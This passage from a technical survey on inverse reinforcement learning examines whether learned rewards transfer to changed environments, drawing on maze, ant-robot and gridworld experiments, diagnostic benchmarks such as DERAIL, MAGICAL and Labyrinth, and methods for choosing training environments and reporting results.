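D(s,a,s′) = exp(f(s,a,s′)) / (exp(f(s,a,s′)) + π(a|s))

Here f is a learned function. The policy receives the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s), where the second term acts as a bonus for randomising. Training settles when the policy matches the demonstrator and the classifier does no better than chance. D is then 1/2 everywhere, so f must equal the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities.

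This is the same log π that sent the agent down the diverted road in the roadworks example, so it is a poor reward to transfer. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms in h have the form of potential shaping, so h can absorb the shaping while g learns the reward. The experimenter keeps g and discards h. Fu and colleagues prove that if the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g equals the true reward and h equals the optimal value function, each up to a constant.

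The proof also requires the dynamics to link all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The chequerboard in the earlier example fails this condition, because black squares are never linked to white ones unless the agent can stay put.

Fu and colleagues first tested the idea on random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions, with reward in only one state. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new dynamics. When g could also depend on the action, the method learned a shaped reward, and a policy trained on that reward did only slightly better than random under the new dynamics.

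### The shifted maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues then ran two larger tests that later papers have often reused. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. It has to go round a wall on the left during reward learning and on the right in the changed maze. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learns to run forwards, and the experimenters then shrink and disable its two front legs. The demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward.

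The table gives the true returns that Fu and colleagues reported for the changed environments, averaged over five runs. The whole-trajectory method, an earlier adversarial design, classifies complete trajectories instead of single steps. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy against a classifier without recovering a reward, so Fu and colleagues moved its old policy directly to the new environment.

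| Method | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| New policy, true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| New policy, adversarial IRL, state-only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| New policy, adversarial IRL, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| New policy, whole-trajectory method, state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Old policy from GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |

The maze result is excellent, with an estimated transfer regret of only 0.37. The ant earned just 41% as much as it did when trained on the true reward, so Fu and colleagues are generous in describing the behaviour in these tests as "optimal or near-optimal". The ant did learn a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling with its hind legs, while the other methods failed to move it forwards at all. The learned reward therefore captured something useful about the task, but training on it closed only about half of the gap between the old GAIL policy and a policy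 trained on the true reward.

Scores in the original environments would not have revealed any of this. On the healthy ant, GAIL's policy scored 1,359 and adversarial IRL's scored 1,239, yet GAIL's classifier is useless as a reward because, when training succeeds, it outputs 1/2 for every input. Restricting a reward to states helps it transfer but can make it worse at describing the original task. On the half-cheetah, another simulated animal, the state-only version of adversarial IRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version that could use actions.

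### A reward that failed in its own maze

Gleave and colleagues repeated the maze test while evaluating their EPIC distance and got a very different result. They trained nine new policies on each reward in each maze. The table shows their average true returns.

| Reward | Policy trained with the reward | New policies, original maze | New policies, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
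| Learned from comparisons of runs | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage (deliberately wrong) | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The policy trained alongside the state-only reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. But new policies trained on the state-only reward did nearly as badly as those trained on Mirage. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable for the steps the original policy took but not for those an untrained policy takes.

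The reward did no better in the maze where it was learned, so the failure was not mainly one of transfer. An experimenter who had tested the reward only in the changed maze would probably have blamed the moved wall.

### Why the results might disagree

One reason may be luck in the reward-learning stage. Because results from adversarial IRL varied a lot between runs, Gleave and colleagues learned five rewards and kept the one with the highest true return. The nine new policies therefore show that this reward reliably failed, but they are little evidence of how often the method produces a good one. As Gleave and colleagues point out, the selection should have favoured adversarial IRL. It would not have helped much if they used the original policy's return, which is weak evidence of the reward's quality.

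The implementations also differed. Fu and colleagues optimised their policies with trust region policy optimisation. Gleave and colleagues used an open-source version of adversarial IRL and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a related algorithm. They trained each new policy for a million steps, which was enough for the true reward but might have been too few for a poorly shaped one. Too little training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the EPIC distance between the state-only reward and the true one was also large, and computing that distance involves no training.

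Other attempts had mixed results. *f-IRL* reports failing to match the original performance of adversarial IRL on the disabled ant, so its comparison reuses the figures from Fu and colleagues. The 130.3 in a later table may therefore be copied rather than replicated. In *oIRL* (2020), whether adversarial IRL gave useful rewards depended on how the ant was changed. Policies trained on those rewards averaged 134.3 when one leg was shorter, but −11.6 when all the legs were twice as long.

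Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the method is sound but that researchers have paired it with the wrong training algorithms. They use both theory and experiments to make this argument.

The theory replaces the requirement that all states be linked. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the optimal policy, let I be the identity matrix, and let |S| be the number of states. The new condition is

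rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

Zhang and colleagues claim that a state-only reward transfers to all dynamics whenever this condition holds. They then treat the transition matrix P as unknown and draw each row at random from all possible probability distributions. Using random matrix theory, they show that the condition almost always holds by a wide margin in large state spaces.

But the condition is not sufficient to identify the reward. On a board with two squares where the agent must switch squares at every step, the matrix P − I has rank 1, as required, but the agent never has a choice, so its behaviour contains no information about the reward. The condition guarantees only that a potential which differs between states changes the reward somewhere. Identifying the reward requires every such potential to change the reward differently for different actions. The random matrices also differ from a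 maze because they let the agent jump from any state to almost any other in one step. Zhang and colleagues extend the result to cases with some obstacles, but in a maze nearly every transition is impossible.

Zhang and colleagues compared PPO, which learns only from the current policy's behaviour, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which also reuses old data. They tested each algorithm both for learning the reward and for training the new policy, on three changed maze tasks and two changed ant tasks, with five runs each. Learning the reward with PPO and retraining with SAC worked nearly as well as training on the true reward in all five cases. Rewards learned with SAC transferred badly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. The choice of algorithm therefore matters, although their explanation relies on a weighting of old data that standard SAC does not use.

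This still doesn't explain the failure that Gleave and colleagues found. They used PPO for both stages, and that combination was one of the two best in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with the simplest maze change. Differences between individual learned rewards or in implementation details remain the more likely causes. To separate these causes, researchers would have to learn many rewards with each implementation and retrain several policies on each reward.

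### When more training makes the reward worse

McKinney and colleagues used a design of this kind. They learned rewards from preference comparisons, in which a judge sees two short segments of behaviour and chooses the better one, so their results are not direct evidence about IRL. The simulated judge had access to the true reward and chose each segment with a probability that grew exponentially with the segment's total reward.

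One experiment in the half-cheetah simulation varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. The number of comparisons stayed the same. For each setting, ten rewards were learned and five new policies were trained on each, giving 50 retraining runs per setting. With longer training, the original policy earned more true reward, but new policies trained on the learned reward earned less. Choosing a setting by the original policy's performance would therefore have selected the one whose rewards were worst for training new policies.

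McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that these retraining failures come from the data. A policy that improves quickly spends most of its time doing well, so the judge sees mostly good segments. The learned reward can then distinguish good running from slightly better running, but the comparisons contain little information about how to get from falling over to running, which a new policy must learn first. The comparisons from an 8-million-step run were indeed concentrated among segments with high true reward, while those from a 1-million-step run covered a wider range. The explanation is plausible, but longer training did not noticeably increase retraining failures in their small gridworlds.

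IRL may have the same weakness, since a skilled demonstrator provides only good behaviour. Adversarial IRL also trains its classifier on its own policy's behaviour, which is clumsy early on, but if each update uses only recent behaviour, later updates can undo what the classifier learned from the early data.

A second experiment used a gridworld with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the outer room, and a single neural network sometimes gave places in the outer room very high scores by accident. Some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the rewards of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original, because the networks' accidental high scores rarely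 coincided. Averaging made almost no difference to the original policies, so testing only those policies would not have revealed its benefit.

### A wrong rule that passes the test

A learned reward can also pass the retraining test in a changed environment for the wrong reasons. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a neural network to predict the true reward in a gridworld from 11 × 11 greyscale images. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which was in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The network was trained on an expert's steps, each labelled with its true reward, which should be easier than IRL, where there are no such labels.

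The network had learned the wrong rule, which was to give 1 when no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise. Its scores were still accurate because the agent covers the block when it reaches the goal. Michaud and colleagues suspected this after measuring which pixels affected the score, and confirmed it with artificial images. When they erased the goal, the network gave a score close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal and put the agent on the first, it gave a score close to 0.

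They then trained new policies in a world with goals in both corners. The learned reward now gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 the rest of the time, so its values were badly wrong. Yet the new policies earned almost the same true return as those trained on the true reward, because covering one of the two goals was still the agent's best option. Michaud and colleagues point out that in a world with an object that removed all the goals when touched, an agent trained on the learned reward would head for that object and earn no true reward.

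Their tests on Atari games show that inspecting a reward can also mislead in the other direction. In Seaquest, the learned reward depended mainly on the score display at the edge of the screen. In Breakout, it depended on the ball, as it should. Removing the score display made the Seaquest reward very noisy and left the Breakout reward unchanged. Yet without the display, the policy trained on the learned reward earned 58% of the return from training on the true reward in Seaquest (up from 41% with the display), and only 35% in Breakout (down from 39%). These percentages are uncertain because removing the display also nearly halved the return from training on the true reward in Seaquest. Still, the more sensible reward did not produce a better policy. Inspection is more useful for choosing which changes to test than for predicting their results.

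### Methods designed for retraining

Later methods have tried to make learned rewards better at training new policies. BC-IRL trains the policy for one step on the current reward, measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the demonstrator's, and works backwards through the training step to find how the reward should change. The policy explores as it trains, so the reward has to guide it in places the demonstrator never visited.

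In the simulation with the moving point, the four demonstrations approached the centre from different directions. Adversarial IRL learned an X-shaped reward that was high along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere, while BC-IRL learned a reward that rose steadily towards the centre from every direction.

Szot and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a goal in at most 20 steps. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a cube with 20 cm sides, and the tests used larger cubes. The table gives success rates over three training runs. The last three columns show results for an existing policy moved to the test setting without further training.

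| Side of test cube | New policy, BC-IRL | New policy, adversarial IRL | Old policy, BC-IRL | Old policy, adversarial IRL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% | 35% |

The middle row is some of the clearest evidence for learning a reward. Only about one goal in eight fell inside the original cube, and new policies trained on either reward did far better than any copied policy. The new policies had the advantage of practising in the new setting, but a learned reward is meant to make such practice possible. In the largest cube, where about one goal in twenty fell inside the original one, policies trained on the adversarial IRL reward did no better than copied ones. When Szot and colleagues excluded the original cube from the tests, the results for the largest cube were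 almost the same, at 78% and 34%.

These experiments changed where the arm started and where it had to go, but not how it moved. With only a hundred demonstrations, a learned reward can fail even when the starting point changes, a change that is harmless in Skalse and Abate's theory.

Part of BC-IRL's advantage may be that policies learn faster from its reward. In the point simulation, Szot and colleagues trained new policies for 5 million steps. When they used 15 million steps for the adversarial IRL reward, the squared distance from the goal fell from 0.53 to 0.08, compared with 0.04 for BC-IRL. The X-shaped adversarial reward peaked in nearly the right place, but an agent that started off the X took a long time to find the peak. The two rewards are therefore almost equally good for identifying the demonstrator's goal, but BC-IRL's is much better for training a policy in few steps.

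*ConTraIRL* (2026) attempts a harder kind of transfer, in which both the dynamics and the goal change. The method learns from complete demonstrations in several source settings, then must produce a reward for a new combination of dynamics and goal. In the tests, it also receives a fifth of the states from one expert run in the target setting, along with labels for the phase of the task. The method is therefore usable only where an expert has already done the new task at least once, so its results are not directly comparable with those of BC-IRL, which received no demonstrations in the test setting.

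A method's improvement over adversarial IRL also depends on how well the experimenters ran adversarial IRL. Zhang and colleagues argue that several earlier papers used an unsuitable training algorithm for one of the two stages, which would have made those papers' own methods look better. Comparing a method with the true reward in the same environment is more informative because it shows how much the method could still improve.

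### Telling a bad reward from a failed training run

The basic control for failed training is to train policies on the true reward with the same algorithm and number of steps. If they also fail, the test provides no information about the learned reward. This control is imperfect. In the changed maze, policies trained on the reward learned from comparisons scored −5.04 and those trained on the true reward scored −6.59, which would make the transfer regret negative. Fully optimizing the true reward can't produce a lower score than optimizing an imitation of it, so the difference must come from the training. One reward may have been easier to learn from, or the results may have varied across the nine runs.

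The test also needs a deliberately wrong reward, such as Mirage, that does worse. Comparing against the old policy is also useful, because a learned reward that does no better has added nothing in that environment. Repeating the training with a larger budget helps distinguish slow learning from a wrong goal, as it did for the X-shaped reward.

Weak training can also hide a bad reward. An agent that explores little may never find the places where the learned reward is too high, such as the outer room in the two-room gridworld. McKinney and colleagues cite earlier work on flawed hand-written rewards in which more capable agents sometimes earned less true reward because they were better at exploiting the flaws. A reward that passes with a small network and a short training run may therefore fail with a stronger agent, even in the same environment.

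The number of runs matters both when learning the reward and when training policies on it. Training nine policies on one reward shows how reliable that reward is, which matters more to someone about to deploy it. Training one policy on each of nine rewards shows how reliable the whole procedure is, which matters more to someone choosing an IRL method, but it can't show whether a failure came from the reward or from the training. The ten-by-five design that McKinney and colleagues used can measure both kinds of reliability.

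Repeating the retraining test won't reveal an error in the learned reward if none of the test environments expose it. The network that based its reward on whether goals were absent would pass every test in which the agent could make a goal disappear only by reaching it. An experimenter would have to build an environment with another way to remove goals to find the error, and would probably do so only after suspecting that the reward depended on their absence.

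## Building sets of environments for testing and for training

An experimenter who can't guess how a learned reward will fail can prepare a varied set of test environments, each designed to expose one kind of failure. Variety also helps during training, because a wrong reward is less likely to fit all of the demonstrations if the demonstrator performs the task in several well-chosen environments.

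### Small tasks that isolate one fault

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built *DERAIL*, a set of tiny diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from people. They wanted each task to be as simple as possible and test one thing, and the whole set to cover many possible faults. They compare the tasks to unit tests in software, which are less realistic than a test of the whole program but show where the problem is.

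One task, RiskyPath, tests for a flaw in the original maximum-entropy formula. The agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe two-step route, or take a shortcut that has an equal chance of ending at the goal or in a state worth −100. The formula models the demonstrator as able to choose the outcome as well as the action, so an algorithm that relies on it may learn a reward that favours the shortcut.

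A pair of tasks can test how an algorithm handles runs that can end early. In one, each step gives a reward of 1, so the agent should continue until time runs out. In the other, each step gives a reward of −1, so it should end the run immediately. Many implementations wrongly give the final state a value of zero, whatever the scale of the learned reward. If the learned reward is positive everywhere, as −log(1 − D) always is, the agent then prolongs every run. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert when the reward was 1 and did worse than random when it was −1. The third had the opposite bias, so each of the three would have looked perfect on one of the two tasks.

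Implementations of adversarial IRL also performed very differently on the suite. On a task where the agent must follow a randomly drawn parabola, one performed nearly as well as the expert and another did worse than random. This makes it more plausible that implementation details explain some of the method's conflicting maze and ant results.

The InitShift task tests the limits of the data instead of the algorithm. The demonstrator starts at the root of a small tree and always goes to the best leaf, which is in the right half. The learner starts in the left half, where it must choose between two leaves that the demonstrator never visited. No method that uses only these demonstrations can do better than guessing, although asking someone to compare the two leaves would show which is better.

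Freire and colleagues averaged each result over 15 runs and scaled it so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1. They scored the policy that each algorithm produced and did not train a new policy on the learned reward, so an algorithm could pass every task with a reward that would fail the retraining test. The tasks are small enough that adding retraining would take little computation.

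### Changing one property at a time

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) applied the same principle to transfer. A simulated robot pushes coloured blocks around a flat workspace, for example to line them up or sort them by colour. People demonstrated each task in one fixed arrangement, and each test variant changed one property. The table gives average scores over all the tasks, where 0 is the score for doing nothing and 1 is perfect. Each policy learned from ten demonstrations.

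| Change from the demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Small shifts in position | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| New block shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| New block colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Completely new layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Other variants changed the number of blocks, the friction and motor strength, or everything at once. The most useful finding was that the policies worked fairly well with new shapes but hardly at all with new layouts, a difference that a single average over all the variants would have hidden. On one task, the robot drove in much the same forward arc wherever it started.

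Separate scores for each kind of change also show which ones a remedy helps with. When Toyer and colleagues added shifted and rotated copies of the training images, cloning's score rose from 0.41 to 0.56 on small shifts but only from 0.13 to 0.14 on new layouts.

They also chose demonstrations from which a human observer could work out the goal, for instance by making it clear when colour did not matter. This makes failures easier to interpret, because an algorithm that fails has missed information the demonstrations contained.

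An experimenter can use MAGICAL to test rewards as well as policies, by training a new policy on a learned reward in each variant, but the published results cover only policies. Toyer and colleagues tried apprenticeship learning, an early form of IRL, but could not get it to work well on most of the tasks. Testing rewards would also be difficult in practice because a comparison policy trained on the true score may have to learn from one number at the end of each run. This is because the score can depend on the whole run, for example on where the blocks end up.

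### Keeping the test environments separate

Many older benchmarks barely distinguish between training and test conditions. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) recorded one expert run of MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The run scored −106.45. They then replayed the same actions from 100 new starting points, without looking at the car's position, and the average score was −104.87, above the −110 that counts as solving the task. An agent can therefore score well on this benchmark without having learned anything about how to respond to its situation.

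Their alternative, Labyrinth, generates mazes and checks that none appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. It also calculates the best action in every square. They trained six imitation methods on 100 mazes of 5 × 5 squares, all with the same start and goal corners. The methods solved between 4% and 75% of the training mazes, but none solved more than 5% of the test mazes.

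Behavioural cloning failed on the test mazes partly because its training was weak. It solved 2% of them at first, 34% after ten times as much training, and 53% when it also used a larger neural network. A researcher who compared a new IRL method with the 2% version would have greatly overstated the benefit of learning a reward.

The best of the original six methods solved 21% of the validation mazes but only 5% of the test mazes, a gap too large to be due to chance. Researchers normally use a validation set to choose settings, which can inflate scores on it, so only mazes that were not used for any choice give a fair measure.

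Researchers have so far used Labyrinth to test only policies. It would also suit tests of learned rewards, because every transition is known. A researcher could calculate the exact best policy for a learned reward in each test maze, so a poor result could not be due to a failure in training the policy.

### Letting the learner set the tasks

These benchmarks reveal a bad reward after it has been learned, but choosing the training environments well can prevent some of the errors. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) showed how much this can help when the learner can set any task.

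Suppose the learner wants to know how much a traveller values each of many places, on a scale from −1 to 1. In every place, she can stay or leave for a reference place worth 0. The learner adds a known bonus or charge to each place and watches what she does. If she stays somewhere despite a charge of 0.5, the place is worth at least 0.5 to her. The learner then adjusts each place's bonus or charge for the next task, halving the range of possible values each time. Seven tasks are enough to find the value of every place to within 0.01. The number of tasks doesn't grow with the number of places, because each demonstration shows her choice in all of them. Amin and colleagues note that a slightly more complex version works by changing only the environment, without bonuses or charges.

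The guarantee is much weaker when the learner can't choose. In their other setting, tasks arrive in any order, and the person demonstrates only after the agent proposes a policy that falls short by more than ε. With d unknown reward values, the agent makes at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

such mistakes. With 20 states, one of which serves as the reference, and ε = 0.1 in units of average reward per step, this allows about 3,900 mistakes. Someone also has to notice each one.

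### Choosing where the current reward might fail

In practice, an experimenter can usually choose only from a limited set of environments. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) proposed a way to choose among them. For each environment, the learner finds the policy with the lowest expected regret under its current beliefs about the reward. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where that policy's expected regret is highest.

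In the junction example, suppose a traveller has always gone to A. The learner considers two candidate rewards equally likely, one in which B is worth 10 and C nothing, and one in which those values are swapped. While the road to A is open, both rewards recommend A, so the expected regret is zero. With that road closed, the agent has an even chance of losing 10 whether it goes to B or C, so the expected regret is 5. The learner therefore closes the road to A and watches where the traveller goes. The rule also avoids environments where actions make no difference, because no policy has any regret there.

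In a maze with three goals, the demonstrator always walked to the nearest one when the layout was fixed. When the learner could move the obstacles, it located all three goals after two demonstrations in each of three layouts.

Kleine Buening and colleagues then tested adversarial IRL on larger tasks with continuous movement. For each task, they created 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing, by adding walls to a maze or changing gravity and the bodies of simulated robots. Every method received 50 demonstrations. For the IRL methods, they trained a new policy on the learned reward in each test environment. The table gives average test scores, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

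| Method | Maze | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| IRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| IRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Demonstrations from several environments helped for the hopper and the half-cheetah, but choosing those environments carefully worked no better than picking them at random. Careful choice did better in the maze and for the swimmer, though with standard errors of up to 12 points, neither advantage is certain. Cloning was useless for two of the robots but easily the best method for the swimmer. The swimmer's movements worked almost unchanged under new gravity, and a learned reward adds little when the right behaviour stays the same.

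### What a teacher who knows the reward could achieve

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, studied an easier version of the problem, in which a teacher who already knows the true reward chooses both the environments and the feedback. There is no such teacher when the reward is unknown, so the results are mainly useful for indicating how much good choices of environments and feedback could help.

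They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each piece of feedback is a judgment that one run is at least as good as another, which rules out every set of weights that would give the first run a lower reward. They prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the weights ambiguous, because some differences between runs never arise there. For example, feedback from a maze without lava can't show how bad lava is.

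The type of feedback also affects how much the possible weights can be narrowed. With five queries, demonstrations narrowed them most, because each one implies that the demonstrated run is better than all its alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them more than demonstrations did, because comparisons can also rank inferior runs against each other.

Their algorithm repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most constraints not yet covered, then picks feedback within the chosen environments in the same way. In tests with 50 small gridworlds, 10 of them held out, the rewards it taught had zero average regret in the held-out worlds, while the same amount of feedback drawn at random left substantial regret. The algorithm used only slightly fewer environments than random selection did (an average of 4.3 compared with 5.2 when the feedback consisted of demonstrations),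 so the benefit came almost entirely from which environments and feedback it chose.

### Choosing environments by the information they add

Villin and colleagues return to a learner that isn't given the reward, and they add guarantees about transfer. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. The demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model, and the learner is given the demonstrator's noise level.

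Let v be a small change to the reward weights. For each environment P, a matrix H_P measures how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour would respond to such a change, through the quantity vᵀH_P v. This is zero for changes that behaviour in P can't reveal, such as potential shaping. Adding up the matrices for all the demonstrations so far gives H, the information already collected. The information gain from another demonstration in P is then

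gain(P) = max over v of (vᵀH_P v) / (vᵀH v)

The learner selects the environment with the largest gain for its next demonstration. It has to calculate the matrices from its current estimate of the reward, because the true reward is unknown.

Suppose that 20 demonstrations with every road open have given 20 units of information about A versus B but only 0.5 about B versus C. Another demonstration with every road open would add 1 and 0.025 units, an increase of 5% on each question. A demonstration with the road to A closed would add nothing about A but, say, 0.25 units about B versus C, an increase of 50%, so the learner would close that road.

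Villin and colleagues prove that, once the learner has enough data, the transfer regret in each training environment is at most that environment's gain times a factor that is the same for all of them. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the environment with the largest gain. To get enough data, the learner first cycles through all the environments in a warm-up phase.

For an environment P outside the training set, the bound on transfer regret has two parts:

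regret in P = Õ(d⋆ d_U / N) + O(g⊥(P) B²)

N is the total number of demonstrations, and d_U is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the training environments can together reveal. The related quantity d⋆ also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are, and B limits the size of the weights. O and Õ omit constant factors, and Õ also omits logarithmic factors.

The first part, estimation error, shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. It does not depend on how many environments the learner had to choose from, so adding redundant environments affects only the warm-up. The second part is a bias that more demonstrations can't reduce. The quantity g⊥(P) measures how strongly behaviour in P depends on aspects of the reward that no training environment reveals. For example, if lava appears only in P, only a training environment with lava can reduce the bias. Whether the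 bias is zero depends only on the dynamics and features, so an experimenter who knows these can check before collecting any data.

The warm-up was unnecessary in the experiments. Using a third of the demonstrations for it increased the worst-case loss by about 15% compared with choosing actively from the start.

### Why an unsolvable maze can be informative

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that generating mazes at random is wasteful, partly because it can produce mazes with no route to a goal, which they say provide no information. Villin and colleagues found the opposite. About a third of their 100 mazes were unsolvable, and their selection rule often chose these mazes.

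The noisy behaviour model explains this. In a solvable maze, the demonstrator walks to a goal and stays there, so its behaviour reveals little about the other squares. When every goal is blocked, nothing the demonstrator does earns any reward, so under this model it moves at random. The learner can infer from this that no reachable square is better than another, which rules out many reward functions that would have sent an agent to the wrong place in a different maze.

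The benefit depends on real demonstrators wandering as the model assumes. A person in an unsolvable maze might instead stop moving or keep testing the walls near the goal. If she stopped, a learner that used this model would infer that she liked that square. Researchers should check how people behave in such mazes before using the mazes as training data.

In these mazes, active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that cycling reached with 100.

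### A thousand unseen environments

Villin and colleagues' main test of transfer used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each training set had ten environments. In "uniformly diverse" sets, all pairs of environments differed by a similar amount in what they revealed about the reward. In "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some environments were nearly redundant and others were very unusual. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers measured each method's largest loss over 1,000 new environments. The table shows these losses averaged over 20 runs and multiplied by 100.

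| Method | Uniformly diverse training | Arbitrarily diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, active selection throughout | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, active selection after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, cycling through environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
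| Robust imitation, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

When the training environments were arbitrarily diverse, active selection reduced the loss by 36% compared with cycling through them. It reduced the loss by only 9% when they were uniformly diverse, because no environment was much more informative than the others.

With both kinds of training set, a reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the demonstrator. This contradicts the usual argument for IRL, which is that rewards transfer better than behaviour. The learned reward probably did worse because it contains errors that made no difference in the original environment but mislead an agent that optimises it under new dynamics. A copied policy only repeats the demonstrator's behaviour, which kept some of its value in this simulation because the reward depended on the action taken in each state.

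Robust imitation, in the last row, copies demonstrations from several environments into a single policy without learning a reward. With uniformly diverse training, its loss was about a quarter of the loss from IRL in one environment, so the variety of the demonstrations mattered more than whether the learner inferred a reward. With arbitrarily diverse training, though, only active selection and Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule clearly beat plain cloning, while cycling barely beat it.

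### How to report transfer

The table doesn't include a random policy, so it's hard to tell whether a loss of 12.63 is large. If a random policy would lose 30 on the same scale, active selection removes 58% of that loss and IRL from one environment removes 19%. If a random policy would lose 300, they remove 96% and 92%, and the difference may not matter in practice.

A scaled score avoids this problem. In each test environment, it adds a random policy to the two policies that transfer regret compares, and uses the true returns of all three:

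score = 100 × (learned − random) / (true − random)

In the junction example with every road open, an agent that goes to A earns 20 and a random policy earns 10 on average. A learned reward that ranks C above B still scores 100 because it sends the agent to A. With the road to A closed, the best return is 10 and the random policy earns 5, but the learned reward sends the agent to C, which earns nothing, so the score is −100. If one environment in a hundred has the road closed, the average score is 98 and the worst is −100.

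A report should include both the average and the worst case. In their main results, Villin and colleagues give only the worst case, while Kleine Buening and colleagues and Larian and colleagues give only averages. A report should also state how many environments the worst case was drawn from, since the largest loss among 1,000 will usually exceed the largest among ten. It should include the raw regret too, because the scaled score becomes erratic in environments where actions hardly matter and the denominator is close to zero.

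A well-trained policy has to set the top of the scale. Cloning scored 130 for the swimmer, which is possible only if the expert whose performance defined a score of 100 was not optimal in the test environments.

The cloning baseline should have the same demonstrations as the reward learner. Active IRL differs from cloning from one environment in two ways, since it learns a reward and uses more varied data. Adding a policy cloned from the varied data separates the effects of the two differences. The cloned policy also needs enough training, as the Labyrinth results show.

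Finally, the unit of sampling should be the environment, not the episode. Suppose an experimenter runs 100 episodes in each of ten environments, and scores have a standard deviation of 20 between environments and 20 between episodes in the same environment. Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 for the mean score. The correct figure is 6.4, because the experimenter has sampled only ten environments. Running more episodes in those environments would hardly reduce the error.

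The same reasoning applies to rare failures. If a reward passes in ten randomly chosen environments, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Passing in 1,000 lowers that limit to 0.3%. Both limits apply to one reward and the population of environments the experimenter sampled. Larian and colleagues also tested the learning method, by generating new environments, a new true reward and new feedback for each of their ten runs.

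### Raising the difficulty one step at a time

The strongest evidence for choosing environments by information gain comes from problems with 20 to 49 states. The demonstrators were simulated and followed the assumed behaviour model exactly, and the learner knew the dynamics. The rewards were linear, but this was hardly a restriction because there were few enough states to give every combination of state and action its own weight. Linearity becomes a restriction in problems with too many states for that, where someone has to choose features that the states share. Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested larger problems, where the advantage of choosing environments was uncertain.

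It is better to start from a setting where the method works and make that setting harder one property at a time. Going straight from these problems to a real robot would change many properties at once, so a failure would be hard to explain.

| Property | Starting level | Harder levels | Likely cause if the score falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 20 | 200, then 2,000 | Too few demonstrations for each state |
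| Dynamics | Known | Estimated from recorded transitions | Errors in the dynamics distort the reward |
| Horizon | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Small reward errors add up |
| Inputs | Separate weight for each state and action | Features, then images of the same states | The reward depends on irrelevant details |
| Demonstrators | Simulated, following the assumed model | Simulated with biases, then people | Wrong behaviour model |
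| Other agents | None | Fixed behaviour, then reacting to the agent | The new policy changes the dynamics |

Each row begins again from the starting level, so a drop in the score has one likely cause. At every level, the experimenter would draw new training and test environments and compare active selection, random selection, behavioral cloning on the same data, and training on the true reward. With about 300 test environments per level, a reward that fails in none of them probably has a failure rate below 1%.

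The experimenter would then need to combine the changes, because difficulties can interact. A learner might handle images when the demonstrator is simulated, and handle human demonstrators when it has a separate weight for every state, but fail when people demonstrate and it sees only images. It could explain a person's mistakes by some detail of the scenery that only the images show.

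## Evidence from navigation, driving, robots and medical records

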